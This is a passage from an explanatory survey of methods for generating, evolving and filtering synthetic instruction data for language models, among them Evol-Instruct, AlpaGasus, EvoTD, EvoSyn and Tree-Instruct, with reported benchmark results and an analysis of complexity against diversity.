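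These findings are compatible with Auto Evol-Instruct's, since Hui and colleagues changed only the evolver while Zeng and colleagues changed the response generator too. Together they support using a small model to rewrite instructions and a strong one to answer them. But better answers do not explain all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, which was 6.3 points with the automated prompts and only 1.8 with the hand-written ones, even though GPT-4 wrote the answers in both cases. A strong model may be worth its cost as an evolver when the prompt is complicated.

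### Arena Learning and the withdrawal of WizardLM-2

The WizardLM team later shifted its focus from making instructions harder to improving answers. *Arena Learning* (2024) simulates Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A judge model replaces the people and picks the better answer, and the results are used to train WizardLM-β. The team repeated this process three times and reported an improvement each time.

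The team also built a test set, WizardArena, and found that its model rankings closely matched those from human votes. This supports using a judge model to rank whole systems, but it is weaker evidence that the individual verdicts, which the training data depend on, are right.

In April 2024, a few months before that paper appeared, the team released WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, the team explained that it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", toxicity testing. It apologized, said it was unfamiliar with the new process because its last release had been months earlier, and promised to complete the test quickly.

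Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that Microsoft required approval from its Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model can do harmful things such as create violent content. The withdrawal had little practical effect because, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and copies were soon all over the internet.

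### From instructions to whole tasks

By 2026, much of the work on evolving data concerned tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task and a program checks whether it succeeded. The model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a teacher's answer to imitate, but each task needs a reliable check.

A typical task for a *terminal agent*, a model that works by typing commands into a computer, includes an instruction, a software environment, tests and a reference solution. If a rewrite changes only the instruction, the old tests may reject a correct solution. The basic prompt in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) therefore has the model revise all these parts together and make sure that the new environment includes every command the solution and tests use.

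*SETA* (2026) divides the work between two agents. An "evolution agent" reads the original files, breaks the task into steps, searches the web for realistic context and drafts new versions. A second agent builds them.

Developers of large models use similar pipelines. For *GLM-5* (2026), a model turned a set of real software tasks into many draft tasks, one agent built them, and another checked that the tests matched the instructions and left no easy way to cheat. This produced thousands of environments. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a pipeline that favours versions of a task with fewer hints and lower pass rates. Pass rates measure difficulty more directly than the 1-to-10 ratings in WizardLM, but a task with faulty tests also has a low pass rate.

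Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, credit Evol-Instruct with pioneering automated scaling of instruction data. They had a model invent tasks that each combine three to five basic skills, such as parsing files and searching graphs. They then trained Qwen3 32B to imitate agents' work on these tasks and on adapted mathematics and programming problems. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for terminal agents, rose from 3.4% to 27.4%.

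An added constraint can make a task impossible. For example, a rule about naming variables may conflict with a ban on intermediate variables. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk by adding one constraint at a time to a programming problem. After each addition, a model must adapt the previous solution so that it passes the original tests and satisfies every constraint so far. A working solution proves that the problem is still solvable, which none of WizardLM's four tests could do.

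### EvoTD step by step

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Task Discovery* that prompts such as "make this problem harder" often produce near-duplicates. Their system, EvoTD, describes each task by the *skills* it requires, such as binary search, and by *complexity attributes*, such as the size of the input. A *proposer* model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments) writes the tasks, and a *solver* learns from them.

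Each task is based on a short Python program. The solver must predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a description and examples. Running the program checks the solver's answer, so the proposer does not have to supply a correct one.

The method works as follows, with tasks invented for illustration:

1. **Seeding.** The proposer writes programs for each skill in a list that a model extracted from existing problems. For binary search, it might write a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list of four.
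2. **Mutation.** The proposer picks attributes that suit the program and writes ten harder variants that need the same skill. One might use a list of 60 numbers with many repeats.
3. **Crossover.** The proposer combines skills that have not yet appeared together. Binary search and graph search could combine in a task to find the smallest fuel tank that lets a truck reach a city.
4. **Checking.** A task must pass three tests. The program has to run, the task has to require the intended skill, and the current solver has to succeed on some attempts but not all.
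5. **Training.** The solver learns from the remaining tasks by reinforcement learning, and the process repeats with the improved solver.

If the solver succeeds on *s* out of *k* attempts, the last test in step 4 requires

$$0 < \frac{s}{k} < 1$$

If the solver attempts each task eight times, a task it completes three times stays in the set. A task it completes all eight times is too easy, and one it never completes is too hard or broken. As the solver improves, some tasks that were too hard become suitable. WizardLM did not match the difficulty of its instructions to the student's ability in this way.

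Ye and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 4B, a model that already reasons at length before answering. The table shows averages over two programming and three mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 55.1 |
| Evol-Instruct | 41.2 | 54.2 |
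| EvoTD, one iteration | 42.3 | 59.4 |
| EvoTD, three iterations | 45.2 | 61.6 |

With Evol-Instruct, average Pass@8 fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had narrowed to a single way of solving each problem. The evidence is weaker than the average suggests, because Pass@8 dropped from 68.3 to 54.8 on one programming benchmark, MBPP+, while the average on the other four rose from 51.8 to 54.1.

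EvoTD had higher Pass@1 and Pass@8 scores than Evol-Instruct on all five benchmarks, so its advantage does not depend on that one. Mutation made tasks harder, lowering the solver's success rate from 56.7% to 51.4%. But leaving out mutation reduced the final Pass@1 average only from 45.2 to 43.9, and leaving out crossover reduced it to 44.4. Much of the gain over the untrained model therefore probably came from the rest of the system, such as the skill-based starting tasks, the checks and the repeated training.

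## Wrong answers, filtering and the choice of teacher

Alpaca's program did not check whether text-davinci-003's answers were correct. Researchers have since deleted or rewritten bad records and tried other teacher models. For some kinds of task, they now use a program to compute the correct answer.

### Faults in Alpaca's records

One Alpaca record asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. text-davinci-003 correctly added the numbers to get 34, but then divided by 5 and got 6.4 instead of 6.8. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) quote this record in *DONKII*, along with others in which the model answered without having the input it needed. It wrote a summary of a New York Times article when given only the web address, although it could not open web pages. It also named a kind of egret when given only the words "Image of a bird". Alpaca's program was supposed to drop tasks that involve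 images, but it searched only the instruction, and here the word "image" was in the input.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such records as errors because a model should ask for missing input instead of inventing it. A student model trained on these records learns to invent missing input.

Volunteers published a corrected dataset, AlpacaDataCleaned, in 2023. They made some corrections by hand and others with rules that could catch problems such as empty answers. To study the faults, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 original records that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with a similar record from it. Three team members compared the pairs without knowing which record came from which version, and counted a fault only when all three agreed. They sorted the 146 faulty records as follows:

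| Fault | Records |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as a placeholder for the input or an answer that repeats the instruction | 77 |
| A need for images, web access or something else a text model lacks | 29 |
| False facts or bad arithmetic | 14 |
| Other wrong answers, including missing ones and ones that ignore the instruction | 13 |
| Too little information to do the task | 13 |

A sixth type, damaged formatting, appeared only in an academic dataset. The counts cover only faults in records that the volunteers had changed or removed, so they don't measure how common faults are in Alpaca's data as a whole.

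For *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had 17 professional language experts examine 6,000 randomly chosen Alpaca records. The experts set aside 1,088, most often because the input was missing or invalid, and revised 46.8% of the rest.

That figure covers more than wrong answers, because the experts had to bring each record up to 95 points out of 100 on criteria that included rich detail and a warm tone. The most common change to an answer was to expand it, which happened in 43.7% of revisions. Only 6.7% of revisions, or about 3% of the records reviewed, mainly corrected a fact or calculation. The true share of false answers is probably higher, because a revision that fixed a fact but had another main purpose was counted under that purpose. The experts also set aside about 300 records as too specialized to judge.

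### How AlpaGasus selects 9,229 records

The experts' review took 129 working days for about a ninth of the dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ALPAGASUS*, gave a similar job to ChatGPT. Their prompt shows ChatGPT an instruction, any input and the response. It asks for a rating of the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, followed by an explanation. If *V* is Alpaca's set of 52,002 records and $G(x)$ is ChatGPT's score for record *x*, the selected set is

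$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge 4.5\}$$

Of the records, 9,229, or 17.7%, reached this threshold. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's own script and called the result AlpaGasus. For the 7B model, three passes through the data took about 216 updates instead of 1,220. Training time on four A100 processors fell from 80 minutes to 14, and the estimated cost fell from $27 to $5, excluding the cost of ChatGPT's 52,002 ratings.

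GPT-4 then compared AlpaGasus's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The comparison covered 730 instructions from four test sets and presented each pair of answers in both orders, because model judges tend to favour one position. AlpaGasus did better on all four sets, at both 7B and 13B.

A smaller dataset alone does not explain this result. Chen and colleagues also tested a random selection of the same size, along with several others:

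| Records | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Random | Worse than AlpaGasus |
| 39,000 | ChatGPT's accuracy score of 4.0 or more | Better than the full data on two of four test sets |
| 6,000 | Random choice from AlpaGasus's records | About equal to the full data |
| 8,000 | Scores from Claude 2, a model from Anthropic | Better than the full data on three of four test sets |
| 2,000 | ChatGPT's scores for helpfulness instead of accuracy | Better than the full data on three of four test sets |

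People preferred AlpaGasus too. Three participants compared the 13B models on 160 instructions, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. Its lead of 19 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Filtering made the model's answers more appealing, but the scored benchmarks show almost no gain in capability. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the 7B model fell from 40.9 with the full data to 38.8 with the selected data, and the 13B model fell from 47.9 to 46.1. On three other benchmarks the selected data did better by less than a point, and the 7B model's half-point gain on HumanEval is less than one problem out of 164.

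The filter also removed programming tasks more often than others. Of the 718 records that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, it kept 85, about 40 fewer than it would have kept at its average rate. Chen and colleagues link this to AlpaGasus's weaker results on coding instructions. Later selection methods also took variety into account.

### What ChatGPT's score rewards

ChatGPT's explanations show that it was rating more than accuracy. It called a comparison of commercial and investment banks mostly accurate but asked for more examples and detail. It scored the comparison 4.0, below the threshold for keeping a record. A list of non-alcoholic drinks scored 4.5 and stayed in, even though it included milkshakes twice. ChatGPT identified the repetition but wrongly listed iced coffee as another duplicate.

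CoachLM, a 6-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on the experts' revisions, provides stronger evidence. After it rewrote Alpaca's records, the share that ChatGPT rated high-quality rose from 17.7% to 78.9%, and the average answer grew from 44 words to 143. The experts had found that few answers mainly needed factual corrections, so better facts are unlikely to explain most of the rise in ratings, and ChatGPT seems to have rewarded fuller answers.

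AlpaGasus's selection thus partly reflects a preference for detailed answers. This preference isn't unique to ChatGPT, since Claude 2's selection worked nearly as well and the human participants also preferred the AlpaGasus model. But GPT-4, the judge, may also favor detail, so its ratings are weak evidence that the selected answers were more often true.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to find errors without a judge. They trained a small model on the data and ranked the answers from least to most probable, using the average probability the model gave their tokens. On a scale where 100 means that every faulty record comes before every sound one, this ranking scored 55.4 on Alpaca's data, compared with about 45 for a random order. Its lead over random order was larger for false facts and bad arithmetic, at 55.7 against 29.8, but that test had only 14 faulty records. A sound answer can also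 be improbable because it is unusual, so using the method as an automatic filter would be risky.

### Curated examples and new answers from GPT-4

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues used only about 1,000 examples. People chose the data, some of which came from forums and wikis. Chen and colleagues contrast this manual selection with their automatic filter.

LIMA suggests that a set of only 1,000 examples can be enough if people choose them carefully. The AlpaGasus experiments don't support 1,000 as a general target. Chen and colleagues' models did worse when trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected records than on all 9,229. High-scoring Alpaca records may be less useful than hand-picked ones, so a student model may need more of them.

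For *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), Peng and colleagues kept all of Alpaca's instructions and had GPT-4 write new answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting model was better than Alpaca at reasoning and mathematics, although both started from LLaMA. This fits the earlier result with Self-Instruct's tasks, where better answers alone also improved the student.

Replacing the answers with GPT-4's keeps the variety that a filter can remove, but it doesn't fix instructions that refer to a missing photograph or article. Chen and colleagues also applied their ChatGPT filter to GPT-4's answers, and only 13,721 of them, about 26%, scored 4.5 or higher. This is another sign that the score measured more than accuracy, since GPT-4 is unlikely to have answered nearly three quarters of these mostly easy instructions inaccurately.

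### Whether a stronger teacher is better

GPT-4's success as a replacement for text-davinci-003 suggests using the strongest teacher available. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. (This is not the Xu of the WizardLM paper.) They had 19 openly available models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on each set of answers. They later repeated part of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student.

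Each score below is the average of the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Teacher | Average of five small students | Llama 3.1 8B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 14.2 |
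| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.2 | 30.3 |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern the "Larger Models' Paradox", though it fits some model families better than others. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than the 27B version for the small students, but not for the 8B student. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in its family, was the best teacher in both columns. Llama 3.1 70B and 405B were practically equal for the small students. Training the same student on different samples of the instructions could shift its score by about a point.

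Differences between model families were larger than most differences within them. Gemma 2 9B was a far better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B for every student in the experiment.

GPT-4 did worst in a separate comparison of seven teachers on a different set of instructions. The 4B student scored 5.7 with GPT-4's answers, 14.9 with Gemma 2 9B's and 16.2 with Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges therefore rated the student's answers lower. Length is probably not the whole reason, since GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected win rate. These tests measure preference, so they don't show whether GPT-4's students gave more wrong answers.

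#### Measuring the fit between teacher and student

Xu and colleagues explain their results by compatibility, meaning how well a teacher's answers suit what the student already knows. They measure it with the loss that the base model assigns to those answers before training. For a dataset *D* and a student with parameters $\theta$, their *compatibility-adjusted reward* is

$$\mathrm{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D, \theta)}$$

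Here $r(D)$ is the average score from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, and $L(D, \theta)$ is the average loss. The constant $\beta$, set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The first teacher scores 10/4 = 2.50 and the second scores 9/3.4 = 2.65, so the second ranks higher despite its lower reward.

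The adjusted measure predicted the ranking of teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reward alone reached 0.871, so most of the predictive power comes from the reward. With a weaker reward model, the adjusted measure averaged 0.798 and the reward alone 0.804, although the paper concludes that the adjustment still helps.

Students trained on answers from their own chat versions provide better evidence for compatibility. Gemma 2 2B scored 12.9 with answers from its own chat version and 11.7 with those from Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen2.5 3B scored 19.8 with its own chat version's answers and 18.8 with the 72B model's. Training a student this way has little practical use, since anyone with access to the chat version could use it instead.

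Xu and colleagues did not study mathematics or complex reasoning in depth, and other factors affect the choice of teacher there. In *EVOSYN*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) generated programming data with DeepSeek-V3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1's long reasoning on these problems slowed generation, and the team also had trouble getting it to follow instructions when writing questions.

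### Why harder instructions bring more wrong answers

A harder instruction usually gives the teacher more chances to make a mistake. If an answer requires *k* steps and the teacher gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^k$$

If each step is correct with probability *p* = 0.97, independently of the others, an answer with 5 steps is correct 86% of the time and one with 20 steps 54% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model may correct an earlier mistake, but longer answers are still more likely to be wrong.

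In *EVOLVESCALER*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as tasks get harder. Each task describes about 7 to 1,200 events, such as purchases and refunds in a household's accounts, and later events can correct or cancel earlier ones. Median accuracy across 14 model configurations fell from 71.2% at the easiest of five levels to 11.3% at the hardest. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best accuracy at the hardest level, 59.3%. If it wrote training answers for the hardest tasks and nobody checked them, about two in five would be wrong.

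Evolving instructions over several rounds can shift a dataset towards tasks like these, and WizardLM's four failure tests don't filter out confident wrong answers. A model judge may not catch them either. Chen and colleagues point out that stronger teachers are also better at writing eloquent wrong answers, which are harder to spot.

### Checking answers by running code

For programming tasks, a computer can run the answer against tests. If a model writes the tests as well, they may also be wrong, and EvoSyn was designed for this problem. Du and colleagues start with a few problems whose tests people have checked, then proceed as follows:

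1. The teacher writes new problems modelled on these examples.
2. For each problem, it writes 16 solutions. It also writes 16 sets of tests, working only from the problem's description.
3. A program runs every solution against every test set, which takes 256 runs.
4. A selection rule ranks the solutions and test sets.
5. The program discards the problem if its test sets do not separate better solutions from worse ones.

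In the best selection rule for programming, a solution's score $q(s)$ is the share of test sets it passes. A test set's score is

$$d(t) = \text{average } q \text{ of solutions that pass } t \; - \; \text{average } q \text{ of solutions that fail } t$$

Suppose four solutions pass 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% of the test sets. If only the first two solutions pass a particular test set, it scores 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If only the first and third pass, it scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, because it hardly distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

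A model found this rule through an evolutionary search that started from a simple hand-written one. Each candidate rule had to pick both a solution that passed the human-checked tests and a test set that agreed with those tests on which solutions were best and worst. The starting rule succeeded at both on 48% of the example problems, and the best rule did more than 10 points better, so the selection is still far from perfect. If most solutions contain the same mistake, the tests may contain it too.

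Du and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing EvoSyn's selection with a random one. For LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, they trained the student models with reinforcement learning on 231 problems, and the two versions of the data differed only in the tests. For AgentBench-OS, which tests agents on operating-system tasks, they trained the students to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

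| Student and benchmark | Before training | Random selection | EvoSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, LiveCodeBench | 17.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveCodeBench | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, LiveCodeBench | 16.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, AgentBench-OS | 1.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentBench-OS | 1.0 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, AgentBench-OS | 1.0 | 32.8 | 44.9 |

EvoSyn's selection improved every student's score compared with random selection, by 2 to 5 points on LiveCodeBench and 4 to 16 on AgentBench-OS. All three students also beat DeepSeek-R1 on AgentBench-OS, where it scored 30.1. This could happen if the checks remove the teacher's failures, so that the students imitate only its successes. But the 129 test tasks also served as the examples for generating the training data, so the students may have practised on very similar tasks. The comparison with random selection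 is more reliable, because both versions had this advantage.

EvoSyn's main practical limit is the number of runs it needs. Doubling both the solutions and the test sets quadruples that number, and even with 16 of each, EvoSyn produced only a few hundred usable tasks per benchmark.

EvolveScaler computes each answer with a program instead of having a model guess it. People write a specification of how events change a situation, and a model turns it into a simulator. The simulator generates the events, describes them in ordinary language and replays them to compute the answer. In one example, the program ignores a duplicate entry and calculates that a household's purchases of $320, $499 and $180, minus a $499 refund, leave a net spend of $500.

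Zhao and colleagues keep a simulator only if it runs reliably, follows the specification's rules and gives the same result on replay. Human checkers found no errors in a random sample of 117 tasks, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

The team then trained an internal Tencent model on 6,000 of the tasks by reinforcement learning. The model improved on all eight benchmarks from other sources, and its average rose from 33.2 to 38.4. Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same tasks with unchecked answers, so the gain may come from practice with long, changing records as much as from correct answers.

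EvolveScaler also needs people to specify each kind of task. More than 20 annotators wrote the 117 specifications, from which the simulators generated about 35,100 training examples. Neither method can check an email, a story or a list of ideas, because no program can compute a correct answer to compare it with.

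## Complexity against diversity

Correct answers are of limited use if the instructions are all easy or all alike. Evol-Instruct tends to increase complexity and diversity together. When ChatGPT turns a request for health tips into one about a night-shift nurse with high blood pressure, the instruction becomes more complex and the dataset gains a topic. If a student model improves after training on such data, the cause may be the harder tasks, the wider range of topics, or both.

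Whether complexity or diversity matters more affects how to spend a budget. Someone who can afford 50,000 answers from a teacher model can buy them for 10,000 instructions in five increasingly difficult versions, or for 50,000 unrelated instructions.

### Measures of diversity and complexity

Self-Instruct measures the diversity of its instructions by counting their main verbs and the objects of those verbs. This count is easy to compute and check, but it ignores the rest of each sentence and leaves out instructions that lack this verb-object structure.

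Other measures use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can group nearby embeddings into clusters and see how many clusters a dataset covers. They can also calculate the average distance between texts. For *n* texts with embeddings $h_1, \ldots, h_n$, it is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\bigr)$$

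where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. "Compose verses on the ocean" and "Write a poem about the sea" should be close by this measure, although their ROUGE-L score is low. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, point out that such general measures work on any text but often miss what matters in a particular field, such as the technique that solves a programming puzzle.

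For complexity, the WizardLM team had ChatGPT rate instructions from 1 to 10. Ratings of this kind have a weakness that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, noticed: when ChatGPT scores examples one at a time, it gives most of them similar scores. (This is not the Liu of CoachLM.)

*#InsTag* (2023) uses tags to measure both complexity and diversity. A model tags each instruction with what the user wants, without a fixed list to choose from. This produces many names for the same thing, so a second step merges variants such as "request for information" and "information request". The average number of tags per instruction then measures complexity, and the number of different tags in the dataset measures diversity.

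These measures can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. Here are two sets of four instructions, with tags invented for illustration:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain the causes of inflation. List the reasons for inflation. Describe the factors behind inflation. Outline the drivers of inflation. | Write a function that sorts names. Write a function that decodes Morse code. Write a function that calculates mortgage payments. Write a function that solves a sudoku. |
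| Different verb-noun pairs | 4 | 1 |
| Tags | Economics, explanation | Programming, sorting, decoding, finance, puzzles |
| Different tags | 2 | 5 |

Set A is four times as diverse as set B when measured by verb-noun pairs, but set B is more than twice as diverse when measured by tags. Set A contains the same request worded four ways. Every instruction in both sets has two tags, so the sets are equally complex by tag count.

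Measures of complexity, such as the number of tags an instruction gets and its difficulty score, can disagree. "Prove Fermat's last theorem" might get only two tags, for mathematics and proof, but deserves a difficulty score of 10. A request for a friendly email in Spanish with a packing list in a table might get five tags but a difficulty score of only 3.

### Auto Evol-Instruct's tag counts

Zeng and colleagues used InsTag's method to compare original and evolved data, with 100 instructions for each version. GPT-3.5 did the rewriting.

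| Starting data | Measure | Original | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Diversity (different tags per instruction) | 2.16 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| Alpaca | Complexity (tags per instruction) | 2.70 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| Alpaca | Student's MT-Bench score | 5.95 | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| GSM8K | Diversity | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.20 |
| GSM8K | Complexity | 4.82 | 4.90 | 5.54 |
| GSM8K | Student's GSM8K score | 56.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
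| Code Alpaca | Diversity | 1.95 | 2.37 | 3.05 |
| Code Alpaca | Complexity | 4.06 | 4.55 | 5.18 |
| Code Alpaca | Student's HumanEval score | 57.9 | 61.0 | 64.0 |

Diversity, complexity and the score rise together in all three groups, so the table can't separate the two possible causes. The measures are also linked by arithmetic. If *N* instructions have *T* tags in total, of which *U* are different, then

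$$\text{complexity} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{U}{N} = \text{complexity} \times \frac{U}{T}$$

An instruction with more tags raises complexity, and it also raises diversity unless the dataset already contains all the extra tags. Evolving Alpaca's instructions raised complexity by 34% and diversity by 46%. If the ratio *U*/*T* had stayed the same, diversity would still have risen by 34%.

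Evolving GSM8K with hand-written prompts raised diversity by 22% but hardly changed complexity, so the student's 4.5-point gain looks like an effect of diversity. With Alpaca's data, replacing the hand-written prompts with automated ones raised complexity by 7% but hardly changed diversity, so the 0.4-point gain on MT-Bench looks like an effect of complexity. Neither comparison is strong evidence with only 100 instructions per version, and the evolved instructions also came with new answers, which could also have raised the scores.

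### Harder instructions on the same subject

In *Tree-Instruct*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to make instructions more complex without changing their subject. They thought that WizardLM's rewrites changed the subject too much to test the effect of complexity alone. In their example, three rounds of deepening add "cutting-edge quantum and classical scientific principles" to an instruction about curbing air pollution.

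They prompt GPT-4 to break an instruction into a tree of its parts, add a set number of nouns or verbs to the tree, and turn the result back into a sentence. They measure complexity by the number of added nodes. The subject still shifted, but less than with WizardLM's deepening prompt. GPT-4 rated the rewrites' consistency with the originals at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for WizardLM's.

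Zhao and colleagues applied this to 1,000 Alpaca instructions, had GPT-4 answer every version, and trained Llama 2 on each set. They also trained it on 4,000 unmodified Alpaca instructions to check whether extra text alone explained the gains. The win rates are from the first version of AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Instructions | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 186,000 | 46.0 |
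| Original | 4,000 | 757,000 | 55.9 |
| 3 nodes added | 1,000 | 386,000 | 59.5 |
| 6 nodes added | 1,000 | 547,000 | 66.4 |
| 10 nodes added | 1,000 | 609,000 | 72.7 |
| WizardLM's deepening, three rounds | 1,000 | 557,000 | 64.2 |

The student trained on the 4,000 simple instructions scored 17 points lower than the one trained on the 1,000 most complex ones, even though the simple set had 24% more tokens. The amount of text therefore cannot explain the whole gain. At a similar number of tokens, adding six nodes beat WizardLM's prompt by 2.2 points, a gap small enough for chance to explain.

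The token budget doesn't control the length of each answer, though. With ten added nodes, the average record was more than three times as long as an original one. A student trained on longer answers tends to write longer answers. GPT-4 rates these higher as a judge, and this win rate isn't corrected for length. Ten new nouns and verbs can also introduce new topics, which InsTag would count as diversity.

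A second experiment partly avoids the problem of length. Zhao and colleagues added three nodes to instructions in 1,147 of about 6,200 ShareGPT conversations. The Llama 2 student's answers became slightly shorter, and its win rate rose from 84.6% to 86.2%. That increase is only 13 of 805 prompts, so it does not show that the large gain from the first experiment would hold without longer answers.

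Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a student model should start with easier instructions. Training on instructions with three, then six, then ten added nodes gave a win rate of 71.0, compared with 62.6 for a random mixture. Training only on the hardest set for the same number of steps did slightly better than the easy-to-hard order, at 72.7. In WizardMath, by contrast, adding easier problems helped, but those problems also increased the amount of training data.

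### Selecting by one property at a time

Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 records at a time from each of two pools and changed only the selection method. The first pool held about 300,000 records from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat (a set of model-written conversations). The second held 100,000 records of lower average quality, about half of them from Alpaca.

The complexity measure started from 2,000 Alpaca instructions. ChatGPT made each one harder five times, using WizardLM's in-depth prompt, then scored all six versions together, which made small differences easier to distinguish. A 7B LLaMA model learned to predict these scores and rated the rest of the pool without further calls to ChatGPT. The same method measured quality, using six increasingly detailed and helpful versions of each answer.

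Their diversity filter goes through the pool one record at a time and skips any record whose embedding is too close to one it has already chosen. (The published rule adds a record if its "distance" from the nearest chosen one is below 0.9. That would favour near-duplicates, so the number is probably a similarity.)

The table gives MT-Bench scores for LLaMA 13B after training on each selection:

| How the 6,000 records were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
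|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT's direct rating of difficulty, from 50,000 records | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Most tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Learned complexity score, from 50,000 records | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Learned complexity score, from the whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Learned quality score, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
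| Embedding-based diversity filter | 6.17 | 4.68 |

In the stronger pool, selecting for any one property with the best available measure raised the score by 0.3 to 0.4. Selecting by ChatGPT's direct rating, which resembles WizardLM's measure of difficulty, did worse than selecting at random. A rating can therefore order WizardLM's rounds correctly and still be a poor way to choose training data.

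The differences between scores are less certain than their two decimal places imply. Liu and colleagues report a second random selection in their diversity experiment, which scored 4.34 on the weaker pool, compared with 4.93 for the first. The diversity filter's 4.68 lies between the two. Selecting the longest responses from that pool worked as well as using the learned quality score, so much of that score's success may come from selecting long responses.

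DEITA, the combined method, multiplies each record's complexity and quality scores, ranks the pool by the product, and applies the diversity filter to each record in turn. With 6,000 records it reached 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.35 for WizardLM's 70,000. Selecting 3,000 records gave about the same score as using the whole pool of 300,000, and with larger selections the score eventually fell. Combining all three properties improved on random selection by 0.62, while the separate gains add up to about 1.1, so the measures probably pick out some of the same records.

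Selecting complex instructions isolates the effect of complexity less cleanly than Tree-Instruct's rewriting does. The instructions with the highest complexity scores may also have longer or better answers, and the student trains on those answers too.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from a broad survey that the quality of training data mainly helps on tasks similar to that data, while its diversity mainly helps on unfamiliar ones. Complexity can help on both, but only up to a point.

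The Super-NaturalInstructions project provides some of the evidence on diversity. Training on more kinds of task made models better at tasks they had not seen, whereas going beyond 64 examples of each kind had little effect. In another study, Bukharin and Zhao selected records using a weighted sum,

$$\alpha \, q + (1 - \alpha) \, d$$

where *q* is quality, *d* is diversity and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Strong weight on quality gave the best average results on AlpacaEval. More weight on diversity made the average worse but helped on the most difficult instructions.

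This pattern is useful but not a law, because the studies behind it use different measures and define "unfamiliar" differently. Havrilla and colleagues also found almost no work on how complexity trades off against the other two properties, so their survey can't show how making an instruction harder compares with adding a new topic.

### How a dataset loses variety

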